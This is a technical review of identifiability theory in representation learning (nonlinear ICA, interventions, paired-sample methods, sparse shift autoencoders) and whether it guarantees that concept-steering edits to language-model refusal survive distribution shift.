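If f is linear, the problem arises only with Gaussian factors. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) restates the classical result that independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for independent factors in a linear mixture, recovers them up to order and scale if at most one is Gaussian. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than its parts are, so the least Gaussian combinations are the original factors.

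This no longer works when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if f can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions. The proof uses a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly spread between 0 and 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. We could also start from weight, or from height plus weight, and construct a second variable independent of it in the same way. Each choice yields a pair of independent "factors" that explains the data perfectly.

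In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old factor. Independence alone is therefore not enough to recover the original factors. A method may still recover them in practice if real data has structure that the method happens to exploit, but that success depends on assumptions about the data and the method.

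To test how well existing assumptions worked, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They compared six methods, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. All were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers with some random noise and then rebuilds it. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores for disentanglement (how well the coordinates separate the factors). Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that scored well on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance. The study addresses whether separate features emerge at all, and it did not test distribution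 shift.

### Data from several environments

The impossibility results assume that all the data come from one distribution. Suppose a second set of prompts, perhaps from another website, has harmful intent with variance 4 instead of 1. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ in that set is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. Requiring the factors to be independent in both sets rules out the rotated pair. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of variation drives many identifiability results that otherwise look unrelated.

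Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned the idea into a general theorem. It needs an auxiliary variable u that we observe alongside the data, such as a class label, a time stamp or the language of a prompt. The main assumptions are:

- Given u, the n factors are independent of one another.
- Each factor follows a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, with k parameters that depend on u.
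- No two settings of the factors produce the same data, apart from noise.
- There are nk + 1 values of u at which these parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways.

For five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, k is 2 and the theorem needs 11 environments. The proof subtracts the data's log-probability in one environment from its log-probability in another. The term that depends on how f stretches space is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves linear equations in known functions of the factors. With enough environments, these equations can be solved. The solution may still be a linear mixture, but under further mild conditions the mixture reduces to a reordering, and each learned coordinate depends on one true factor.

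One exception matters for safety edits. Suppose the factors are Gaussian and only their means change between environments. If the mean of s₁ rises by 1, then y₁ rises by 0.71 and y₂ falls by 0.71, but both keep variance 1 and stay independent. The rotated pair fits as well as before, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that adding more environments of this sort never removes the ambiguity. The difference-of-means vector from the refusal example relies on this kind of information, since it records only how two averages differ.

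Even where the theorem applies in full, it leaves each factor's scale unknown, and the scale may be nonlinear. A one-unit step along a coordinate could then change the factor a lot at one point and only a little at another, so a developer cannot determine from identification alone how strong to make an edit. In the simplest models, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note, the method recovers only the square of each factor. If the factor were politeness, a very rude prompt and a very polite one would get the same value, and an edit that raised that value could make the model either ruder or more polite.

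In simulations with five factors and 40 environments of 1,000 samples each, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones exceeded 95%. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did much worse. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, and the test measured recovery, not performance in a new environment. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the method's guarantee also requires an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, an approximation that can represent the true distribution of factors given data, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also held for discrete data, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

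Independence within each environment is probably the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy with real prompts. In the pathogen example, topic and vocabulary would be correlated in almost any collection of prompts, whatever website or language it comes from.

### Interventions on single factors

When factors influence one another, researchers have to replace the independence assumption with something else. Most recent theorems use data from interventions. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard types of intervention. A do-intervention fixes a factor at a constant. A perfect intervention cuts the factor off from its causes but lets it vary at random. An imperfect intervention changes how the factor responds to its causes without cutting it off from them.

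*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows why every factor needs an intervention. In the following two models, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with variance 1.

Model A: Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Model B: Z₂ = ε₂, Z₁ = ε₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂

In model A the second factor affects the first, and in model B the two are unrelated. Substituting the noise terms gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂ in both, so the models produce the same data. Their data also match after an intervention that reduces the variance of Z₂ to 1/4. A perfect intervention on Z₁ separates the models. In A it removes the effect of Z₂ on Z₁, so with the noise unchanged the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8. In B there is no such effect to remove, and the variance stays at 20. An imperfect intervention that changed only the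 variance of ε₁ would leave the models indistinguishable, because B's factors are A's noise terms. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) gives essentially this reason for requiring perfect interventions.

The number of interventions needed depends on how much one assumes about f and about the relations among the factors. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes almost nothing about the factors but requires f to be a polynomial. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) instead assume linear Gaussian relations among the factors and allow a general nonlinear f. All the results in the table except the one in the last row also use data without interventions.

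| Theorem | Relations among factors | Mixing function f | Interventions per factor | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect | Order and units |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention | Order, units and zero point |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Any smooth invertible function | Many do-interventions | Order and a possibly nonlinear scale, with some error |
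| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Any smooth invertible function | One perfect | Order and units |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | Any, barring coincidences | Any smooth invertible function | One perfect | Order and a possibly nonlinear scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, more factors | Any, barring coincidences | Any smooth invertible function | Two different perfect ones | Order and a possibly nonlinear scale |

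The proof for polynomials has two steps. Suppose first that there is one factor, and that both the true f and the learned decoder are quadratic. If the learned coordinate were a quadratic function of the factor, the decoder would square it and produce a term of degree four, but the data contain no terms above degree two. So the coordinate must be a linear function of the factor. With several factors, it must be a linear mixture of them plus a constant, say a·s₁ + b·s₂ + c. The second step uses a dataset in which an intervention has fixed s₁, and requires the coordinate to be constant there. Since s₂ still varies, b must be zero, so the coordinate depends only on s₁.

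In Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, an intervention can be an experiment or a selection of data in which one factor is constant, such as images with the same background colour. A developer could select prompts written in the same language, but it is hard to see how anyone would select prompts with exactly equal harmful intent.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated polynomial data with six or ten factors. With one intervention per factor, the average correlation between learned and true factors was between 95% and 100%. They also tested it on pictures of two balls in a box, where the factors are the balls' four coordinates and f is not a polynomial. One intervention per factor gave correlations of only 33% to 43%. Five per factor raised them to 77% to 88%, and using up to nine helped little more. These results support the theory, but the picture experiment needed several interventions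 per factor to separate the coordinates even incompletely.

Weaker interventions still allow partial recovery. In the linear setting, imperfect interventions are enough to determine which factors are upstream of which others, but not the exact causal graph. With polynomial mixing, imperfect interventions that make a factor's range independent of its causes can separate groups of factors, but not the factors within each group. Separating groups might be enough for steering if Joshi and colleagues are right that steering needs only a concept's subspace.

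A language model may represent more factors than an activation has dimensions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per factor is still enough in this case if the mixture is linear and the noise isn't Gaussian. But covariances alone no longer determine the answer, so a method has to estimate other properties of the distribution, such as higher-order cumulants, which generally take more data to estimate well.

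### Pairs of samples and sparse changes

Observing the same case before and after a change gives more information about the underlying factors. If we rewrite the prompt with harmful intent 1 and rudeness 0 to raise rudeness to 1 and leave everything else the same, one coordinate changes in the true factors. In the rotated pair, both change, with y₁ going from 0.71 to 1.41 and y₂ from −0.71 to 0. A method that selects for representations in which few coordinates change will therefore rule out the rotation.

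Locatello and colleagues developed this idea in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), using pairs of images that share at least one factor. They proved that the factors can be separated if we know how many changed between the two images, even if we don't know which. The factors must be independent, and the set of changed factors has to vary enough across pairs. If every rude rewrite is also shorter, no amount of such data can separate rudeness from brevity. The method also leaves the order of the factors unknown, along with a possibly nonlinear scale for each. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2022), Lachapelle and colleagues use sparsity in time instead. They assume that each factor depends on only a few of the earlier factors or actions. If the pattern of these links differs enough from factor to factor, a method that looks for the sparsest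 pattern recovers the factors individually. Sparse shift autoencoders apply the idea of sparse changes to pairs of language-model activations.

Pairs amount to counterfactual evidence, the top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, so they are hard to get. In a simulator, a researcher can move one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. But a person who rewrites a prompt to be ruder may also change its length, vocabulary and how sincere it sounds.

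The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts that naturally occurring shifts change few mechanisms, so it would be convenient if they could replace these pairs. Perry and colleagues use this sparsity to find the causal arrows between variables that are already measured. When only one of two mechanisms changes, they tell cause from effect by contrasting the causal and reverse splits. With more variables, they count how many mechanisms change under each candidate graph, and with enough sparsely changing datasets the true graph very probably has the lowest count. The theorem does not find the variables themselves, which a developer working on activations does not yet have.

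### Restricting how factors mix

All the theorems so far rely on extra data. Another option is to restrict f, based on the ICM principle. If different factors affect the data through independent mechanisms, those mechanisms shouldn't be tuned to one another. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), by Gresele and colleagues, turns this into a condition on the Jacobian, the matrix whose columns record how x responds to a small change in each factor. The columns must be perpendicular at every point. The intuition is that independently chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

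For example, let x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = 2s₂. The columns are (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are perpendicular. For the rotated factors, the columns are (1, 2)/√2 and (−1, 2)/√2, and their dot product is (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5. The rotated pair violates the condition, so we can reject it without further data. But if both factors affect the data equally strongly, with x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂, the rotated columns are also perpendicular, and we can't use the condition to tell the two pairs apart.

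*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that a 2021 theorem excludes Darmois's solutions without an auxiliary variable. This removes the best-known family of false solutions but does not prove that only the true one remains. A stricter condition would settle the matter but is too strong to be useful. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the columns are perpendicular and all have length one everywhere, f must be linear apart from a constant. Perpendicularity also depends on the coordinates used for x. A network could stretch its activations along one axis and compensate in the next layer, which would change the angles between columns without changing what the network does.

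### Identification is not extrapolation

Theorems that guarantee recovery of the true factors compare representations on the support of the training data, meaning the region where the data have positive probability. They don't by themselves constrain what a representation does elsewhere. Komanduri and colleagues write that such a guarantee implies robustness and generalizability, which is too strong a claim for an edit that has to keep working on new data.

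Suppose the learned decoder is f(s₁, s₂) = (s₁, s₂), and the true mixing function is the same except that it adds (s₁ − 1)²(s₂ − 1)² to the second output when both factors exceed 1. Both functions are smooth and invertible. If the training data contain values above 1 for each factor, but never for both at once, the two functions agree on every training example and the learned representation matches the true factors exactly. For a new case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 2, the true function produces (2, 3), so the learned representation gives the second factor as 3 instead of 2. An edit that subtracts the usual amount would leave some of that factor in place, or remove too much if the error had the opposite sign. This case violates the fourth assumption, that the shifted data stay within the tested range, even though the model satisfies the first assumption exactly.

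Further assumptions about f can extend the guarantee to new combinations. If f is a polynomial, as in Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, its values on any small region determine it everywhere, so a learned polynomial decoder would remain correct on combinations absent from training. This extrapolation depends on the assumed form of f. If that form is only approximately right, the errors can grow quickly outside the training range.

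Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) use a less restrictive form in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. An additive decoder is a sum of functions, each of which takes one factor or one group of factors:

f(s₁, s₂) = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂)

Suppose the training data include the combinations (a, b), (a′, b) and (a, b′), but not (a′, b′). Additivity determines the missing one:

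f(a′, b′) = f(a′, b) + f(a, b′) − f(a, b)

Some models build their output by adding together a separate contribution from each group of factors. Under certain conditions on the decoder and the training data, such a model provably separates the groups and gives the right output for new combinations of familiar values. The proof doesn't cover values of a single factor that never occurred in training. The result naturally applies to images of several objects that don't overlap, since each object contributes its own pixels. When one object hides another, the contributions no longer simply add up. Language has many similar interactions. For example, whether "kill" signals violence depends on whether its object is a person or a Python process, and adding separate contributions from the verb and its object would miss that.

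### Do separated factors help image models generalize?

Around 2021, several groups tested whether disentangled representations helped image models on new data. Their networks were small by current standards, and none of the groups edited a language model in these tests. But researchers generated most of the images from known factors, so they could measure both how well a representation separated the factors and how the data had shifted, which is rarely possible with text.

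Locatello and colleagues' large study had already cast doubt on the related expectation that a classifier built on a well-separated representation would need fewer examples. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and found that more disentangled models did not reliably have higher ratios. They cautioned that few of their models separated the factors well.

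In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues tested directly whether models generalize to new combinations of factors. They trained three classes of VAE on two datasets of simple shapes, left out certain combinations, and asked the models to reconstruct images with the missing ones. The models managed only the easier cases, however well they had separated the factors. The outcome was the same when the decoder received the true factors as input, which made the separation perfect by construction. This strongly suggests that generalization requires more than separation, as we would expect from the difference between identification and extrapolation.

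In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images in which certain pairs of factors were correlated, and found that the correlations carried over into the learned coordinates. They could correct a trained model with a small number of labels, or prevent the problem during training by using pairs of related images. If a coordinate combines two correlated factors, editing it would move both, contrary to the assumption that an edit moves only one.

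Dittadi and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021). Their dataset had a million simulated images of a robotic setup and over 1,800 annotated photographs of the real one. They distinguished two kinds of shift. In the first, the later classifier was given new values of a factor, but the encoder (the part of the network that computes the representation) had been trained on such images, and better separation went with better performance. In the second, the images were new to the encoder as well, and separation was much less helpful.

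These findings are compatible because separate features help when the part of the network that computes them still works on the new data and only later parts have to adjust. They help much less when the computation of the features itself fails. For a safety edit, the first case might be a change in how often a familiar kind of request appears, and the second might be a jailbreak in a format the model has hardly seen. Developers most need the edit to work in the second case, where separation helps less. The limited gains from modular training penalties in *Causal Triplet* also suggest that separation is useful but insufficient.

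### Which assumptions could someone check?

A theorem is useful to a developer only if the developer has some way to tell whether its assumptions hold. In a trained language model, most of these assumptions concern unobserved factors. Some still have testable consequences, and a failed test would be evidence against the assumption, though passing would not prove it. In the linear setting, for example, an intervention on a single factor changes the inverse covariance matrix of the data by a matrix of rank one or two, and Squires and colleagues built a statistical test from such consequences.

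| Assumption | Where it matters | Could a developer check it in a trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| The factors are independent within each environment | Khemakhem and colleagues | Only for labelled factors. Independent learned coordinates prove nothing, since Darmois's construction always produces some. |
| The environments differ in enough ways | Khemakhem and colleagues | Partly. Activations should differ between environments in their spread as well as their average. |
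| Different factors always give different activations | All the theorems on hidden factors | Partly. If no classifier can read a labelled factor from the activations, the assumption is doubtful. |
| The number of factors is known | von Kügelgen and colleagues | Rarely. In a linear model without noise, the rank of the covariance matrix gives it, but only if there are no more factors than dimensions. |
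| Each intervention changes one mechanism and cuts it off from its causes | Squires and colleagues, von Kügelgen and colleagues | Partly. The rank test can expose violations in the linear case. Otherwise, a developer can check only the factors on a list. |
| Few factors differ within a pair | Locatello and colleagues (2020) | Partly. People can compare the two texts for the differences they think of. |
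| The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular | *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* | No. The check needs the true factors, and a learned decoder may satisfy the condition with the wrong ones. |
| The mixing function is polynomial or additive | Ahuja and colleagues, Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) | Yes, in part. Leave out some combinations of labelled factors and see whether the fitted function predicts their activations. |
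| Training found the best solution with enough data | Every method built on these theorems | Partly. Runs with different random seeds should agree, though they could all agree on a wrong answer. |

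## Do the proofs apply to the activations of language models?

Nobody can write down the function that turns concepts into a language model's activations, so researchers who want a guarantee usually assume that it is linear:

h = Ac

In the formula h = Ac, h is the activation, c lists the values of all the concepts in a text, and each column of the matrix A is the direction of one concept. (Many papers write z instead of h.) This is a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. If the only concepts were harmful intent and rudeness, h would be the amount of harmful intent times its direction plus the amount of rudeness times its direction. Raising harmful intent by one unit would then move the activation the same distance in the same direction in every prompt, whatever its language or topic, and a developer who knew that direction could reuse it anywhere. The hypothesis therefore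 assumes much of what must be proved to show that an edit survives a distribution shift.

Researchers also use "linear" in looser ways, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three. First, it can mean that the vectors between words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", are parallel across pairs. Second, it can mean that a linear classifier, or probe, can read the concept from activations. Third, it can mean that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. An edit needs the third, and evidence from probes doesn't establish it. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to respond partly to gender.

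### The argument at the last layer

The best theoretical support for linearity concerns the last layer, because there the model computes its predictions by a simple formula. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector w(y), and the probability that it comes next is proportional to exp(h·w(y)). Comparing y with some reference token y₀ gives

log [P(y | text) / P(y₀ | text)] = h·(w(y) − w(y₀))

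Suppose a second model, with activations h′ and token vectors w′, makes exactly the same predictions. Then the right-hand sides for the two models are equal for every text and token. Let W be a matrix whose rows are the differences w(y) − w(y₀) for as many tokens y as h has dimensions, with the tokens chosen so that the rows are linearly independent. Let W′ be the matrix of differences for the same tokens in the second model. Then Wh = W′h′, so h = W⁻¹W′h′, which means that the first model's activations are a linear transformation of the second's.

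In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend this result to models with different numbers of dimensions and to models without enough independent tokens. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that a flat boundary separates English texts from others. This helps explain why different models share linear properties, but it doesn't show that any particular concept is linear. The theorem also requires identical predictions, which two separately trained models never quite have.

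Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to derive linearity from training itself. They assume that discrete concepts generate both the text and the next token, and that the text and next token together nearly determine the concepts. They also need enough tokens that individually reveal little about the concepts. Under these and some milder conditions, the last-layer activation is approximately

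h ≈ A·[log P(c = cᵢ | text)] + b

This differs from h = Ac in two ways. First, the list in brackets has an entry for every combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts would need about a million entries, far more than the activation has dimensions. Second, each entry is the log probability of a combination given the text, so the activation is linear in these log probabilities and not in the concepts themselves. If a jailbreak hides its harmful intent well, harmful intent is improbable given the text, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the activation to resemble that of an openly harmful request.

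These arguments don't cover the earlier layers, where developers usually steer refusal. The difference between layers matters because refusal vectors work mostly through attention, as Cheng and colleagues found, and no attention follows the last layer.

### Concepts that can vary freely

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't become both French and Russian. The definition only requires each combination to be possible, however rare, so topic and technical vocabulary in the pathogen example are separable even though they are strongly correlated in the developer's data.

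Park and colleagues then prove that if a concept has a direction of the right kind, adding it at the last layer makes the target concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of separable concepts unchanged. A developer wants both effects from an edit. But the proof covers only concepts whose value can be read from the next word alone. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that concepts such as truthfulness don't correspond to specific pairs of tokens. Harmful intent seems to have the same problem. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

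Predictions determine last-layer activations only up to an invertible linear transformation, which can change the angles between directions and therefore the effect of directional ablation. Suppose one model's activation is (intent, rudeness), and a model that makes the same predictions has (intent + rudeness, rudeness). A prompt with both concepts at 1 gives (1, 1) in the first model and (2, 1) in the second. The direction of intent is (1, 0) in both models, and ablating it leaves (0, 1). That means intent 0 and rudeness 1 in the first model, as the developer wanted, but intent −1 and rudeness 1 in the second. Adding a steering vector avoids the problem, because the vector transforms as the activations do.

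Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a "causal inner product" that makes separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the token vectors and report that in LLaMA-2 it reflects the meanings of words. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, disputes this evidence, arguing that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where, according to the theory, it should not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. A developer relying on one would have to specify which, since addition and ablation require different ones.

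### The cylindrical challenge

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that each concept has a fixed direction but reject the idea that separable concepts are always perpendicular. A d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d freely varying concepts, some of their directions must overlap under any inner product, and steering one concept will affect others.

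Overlap also makes it unclear which concepts changed when an activation moves. Suppose three concepts are represented by the arrows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space. If an activation moves by (1, 1), either the first two concepts changed or only the third did. Gao and colleagues prove that this ambiguity always arises when there are more concepts than dimensions.

The hypothesis describes steering with a cylinder whose axis runs from a prompt's activation to the activation of a version that expresses the target concept. This axis differs from prompt to prompt, so a steering vector built from many prompts never lies exactly along it, and the leftover part points sideways. Some sideways directions help bring out the concept and others suppress it, depending on which other concepts the prompt contains. According to the hypothesis, one can calculate the size of the sideways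 part from the axis and the steering vector, but can't predict from them whether it will help or hinder.

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions on 100 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of a steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. They then compared pairs of prompts steered towards the same concept. Prompts with similar axes did not tend to need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero), which suggests that the axis does not determine the outcome.

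This is good evidence that a difference vector is not enough to predict the outcome for a single prompt. It is weaker evidence for a cylinder, because the correlation would also be near zero if the outcome depended on something else about the prompt, for example because later layers are nonlinear. The experiments did not compare old data with new. But if the hypothesis is right, a shift that changes which other concepts accompany the target could make a helpful sideways component harmful, even if every concept kept its direction.

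### Learning from differences between texts

A method for recovering concepts can avoid some of these difficulties if it doesn't try to recover all of them at once. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, work with pairs of texts. They give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three differ between them. If h = Ac, subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything the texts have in common:

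h̃ − h = A(c̃ − c)

A sparse shift autoencoder has a linear encoder that turns this difference into a short list of estimated concept changes, and a linear decoder that rebuilds the difference from the list. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero changes below a limit. (In practice the limit applies to the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimize.) Nobody has to label the concepts or say which ones changed. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

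1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
3. The changes in the data, taken together, span every direction in the space of varying concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other varying concept. The sizes of the changes also follow a continuous distribution.

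The first three assumptions give linear identifiability. Since the true concept changes would allow perfect reconstruction, every optimal solution must also reconstruct perfectly. A linear encoder can do this only if it preserves all of the changes, so its output must be an invertible mixture of the true concept changes.

Linear identifiability isn't enough for steering, because it allows the learned coordinates to be mixtures of concepts. A developer steers by adding one column of the decoder to the activation, and if the coordinates are mixed, that column changes several concepts at once. To separate the concepts, the developer would need labelled pairs in which only one concept changes.

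The fourth assumption and the limit on nonzero changes rule out the mixtures. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in harmful intent, a third only in rudeness, and a third in both. On average, 4/3 true concepts change per pair. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, a change in either concept alone moves both new coordinates, and a change in both concepts almost always does too. The average therefore rises to 2, which exceeds the limit. Joshi and colleagues, following an earlier proof by Lachapelle and colleagues, show that under these assumptions any solution that mixes the concepts raises the average. If the limit equals the true average number of changes, the method recovers each concept up to order and scale.

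If harmful intent and rudeness always change together, the true average is already 2, and the limit no longer excludes the rotation. If they also change in fixed proportion, the third assumption fails as well, and the method finds a single direction that combines the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. A developer whose harmful prompts all contain violent verbs therefore needs different prompts, because changing the autoencoder will not separate harmful intent from violent verbs.

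The proofs require the sizes of changes to be continuous. Suppose instead that every change has size exactly 1, and that the two coordinates are replaced with intent and rudeness minus intent. A change in intent alone then moves both coordinates, while a change in rudeness alone or in both concepts moves only one. The average number of coordinates moved is again 4/3, so sparsity can't distinguish this mixture from the true coordinates. Many concepts that interest developers, such as whether a prompt is in French, are naturally all-or-nothing.

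Joshi and colleagues say that pairs are easy to get because one can draw two texts at random from a dataset. But random texts may differ in thousands of ways, and the second assumption allows no more varying concepts than dimensions. Gao and colleagues' argument about overlap applies here. The sparse shift autoencoder doesn't require concepts to be perpendicular, but the pairs may have to be chosen carefully to keep the number of varying concepts within that limit.

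If all four assumptions hold, a correct direction stays correct on every new prompt for which h = Ac. But training on pairs from one source can't show whether h = Ac also holds for prompts from other sources.

### How well do sparse shift autoencoders recover concepts?

The usual score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Each learned coordinate is matched to one true concept so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, and the MCC is the average over the matched pairs. For example, if the first coordinate has absolute correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 with two concepts, and the second has 0.3 and 0.8, the best matching pairs the first coordinate with the first concept and the second with the second, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A perfect score is 1. Badly mixed coordinates can still score fairly high. If two concepts are independent and equally variable,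 coordinates that are rotated 45 degrees from them score 0.71.

Joshi and colleagues used last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some of their datasets were small sets of word pairs, such as the English and French names of a household object. Others came from existing benchmarks on truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. They compared their method with large pretrained SAEs, including GemmaScope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and with probes trained on concept labels.

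| Data | Gemma: sparse shift | Gemma: GemmaScope | Gemma: labelled probe | Pythia: sparse shift | Pythia: pretrained SAE | Pythia: labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
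| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The most impressive result is on correlated concepts in Gemma, 0.90 against 0.58 for the pretrained SAE, GemmaScope. In Pythia the gap over the pretrained SAE almost vanishes, so the Gemma result may partly reflect a poor match between GemmaScope and these word pairs. The "correlated" concepts were also unusual because they exclude each other. Each word pair changed from English to either French or German, never both. Developers face a harder problem with harmful intent and violent vocabulary, which can vary separately but usually occur together.

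On the refusal data, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.62 in Gemma, almost the same as GemmaScope. For a single concept, that score means the best coordinate explains about 39% of the variance in the labels (0.62²), compared with 81% for the labelled probe. The information was in the activations, but the unsupervised method didn't isolate it. One or more of the assumptions behind the theoretical guarantee may fail on this data, or training may not have found the best solution.

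A higher MCC doesn't guarantee better steering either. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more coordinates than there were concepts, the MCC fell from 0.93–0.99 to 0.69–0.76, but steering accuracy rose. They warn against using MCC alone to compare models.

Steering accuracy here is the cosine similarity between a learned steering vector and the actual difference between two activations, on held-out pairs that differed in one concept. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The test for distribution shift used the same measure on a vector for English to French, which was learned from words for occupations and applied to words for household objects. The sparse shift vector stayed closer to the true difference than the SAE vectors, which did no better than simple baselines.

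This test involves an actual shift, and its result supports the prediction that a better-separated direction transfers to a new topic. But it covered only one easy concept, in single words at the last layer, and didn't check whether the model would then write French. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure of an edit, because a steering vector with a similarity of 0.9 still has a perpendicular component 44% as long as the vector itself. On Gao and colleagues' account, that component could determine whether steering works. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a refusal edit would keep changing refusals on new kinds of prompt.

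Joshi and colleagues did measure behaviour in another experiment, but without a stated distribution shift. They derived vectors for gender from biographies and added them while Gemma continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". The sparse shift vector produced female pronouns at lower strengths than the GemmaScope vector. The CEO leaves the company in nine of the twelve published steered continuations of this prompt and in none of the three unsteered ones, which suggests that steering changed more than the pronouns. This may be because "announced her" leads naturally to "resignation", or because the vector carries other associations, and counting pronouns isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

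Choosing the last layer may matter less than the theory suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, cosine similarity was highest at the last layer but almost as high around layers 13 to 15, where developers are more likely to steer.

### Defining concepts by the behaviour they change

A developer who wants to edit refusal needs to find only the concepts that affect it. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, similarly limit their search to concepts that affect the behaviour being studied. In their running example, a model reads a short biography and says whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants and others with medium incomes the answer depends on gender. Two concepts, occupation and gender, therefore produce four classes of behaviour.

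A concept differentiates two classes if, for some example in the first class, replacing that concept's value with the value from an example in the second changes the behaviour to match the second class, and replacing any other single concept never does. For example, gender differentiates the two medium-income classes. The key sparsity assumption is that every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes. Goyal and colleagues also assume that the log-odds of each class are linear in the concepts.

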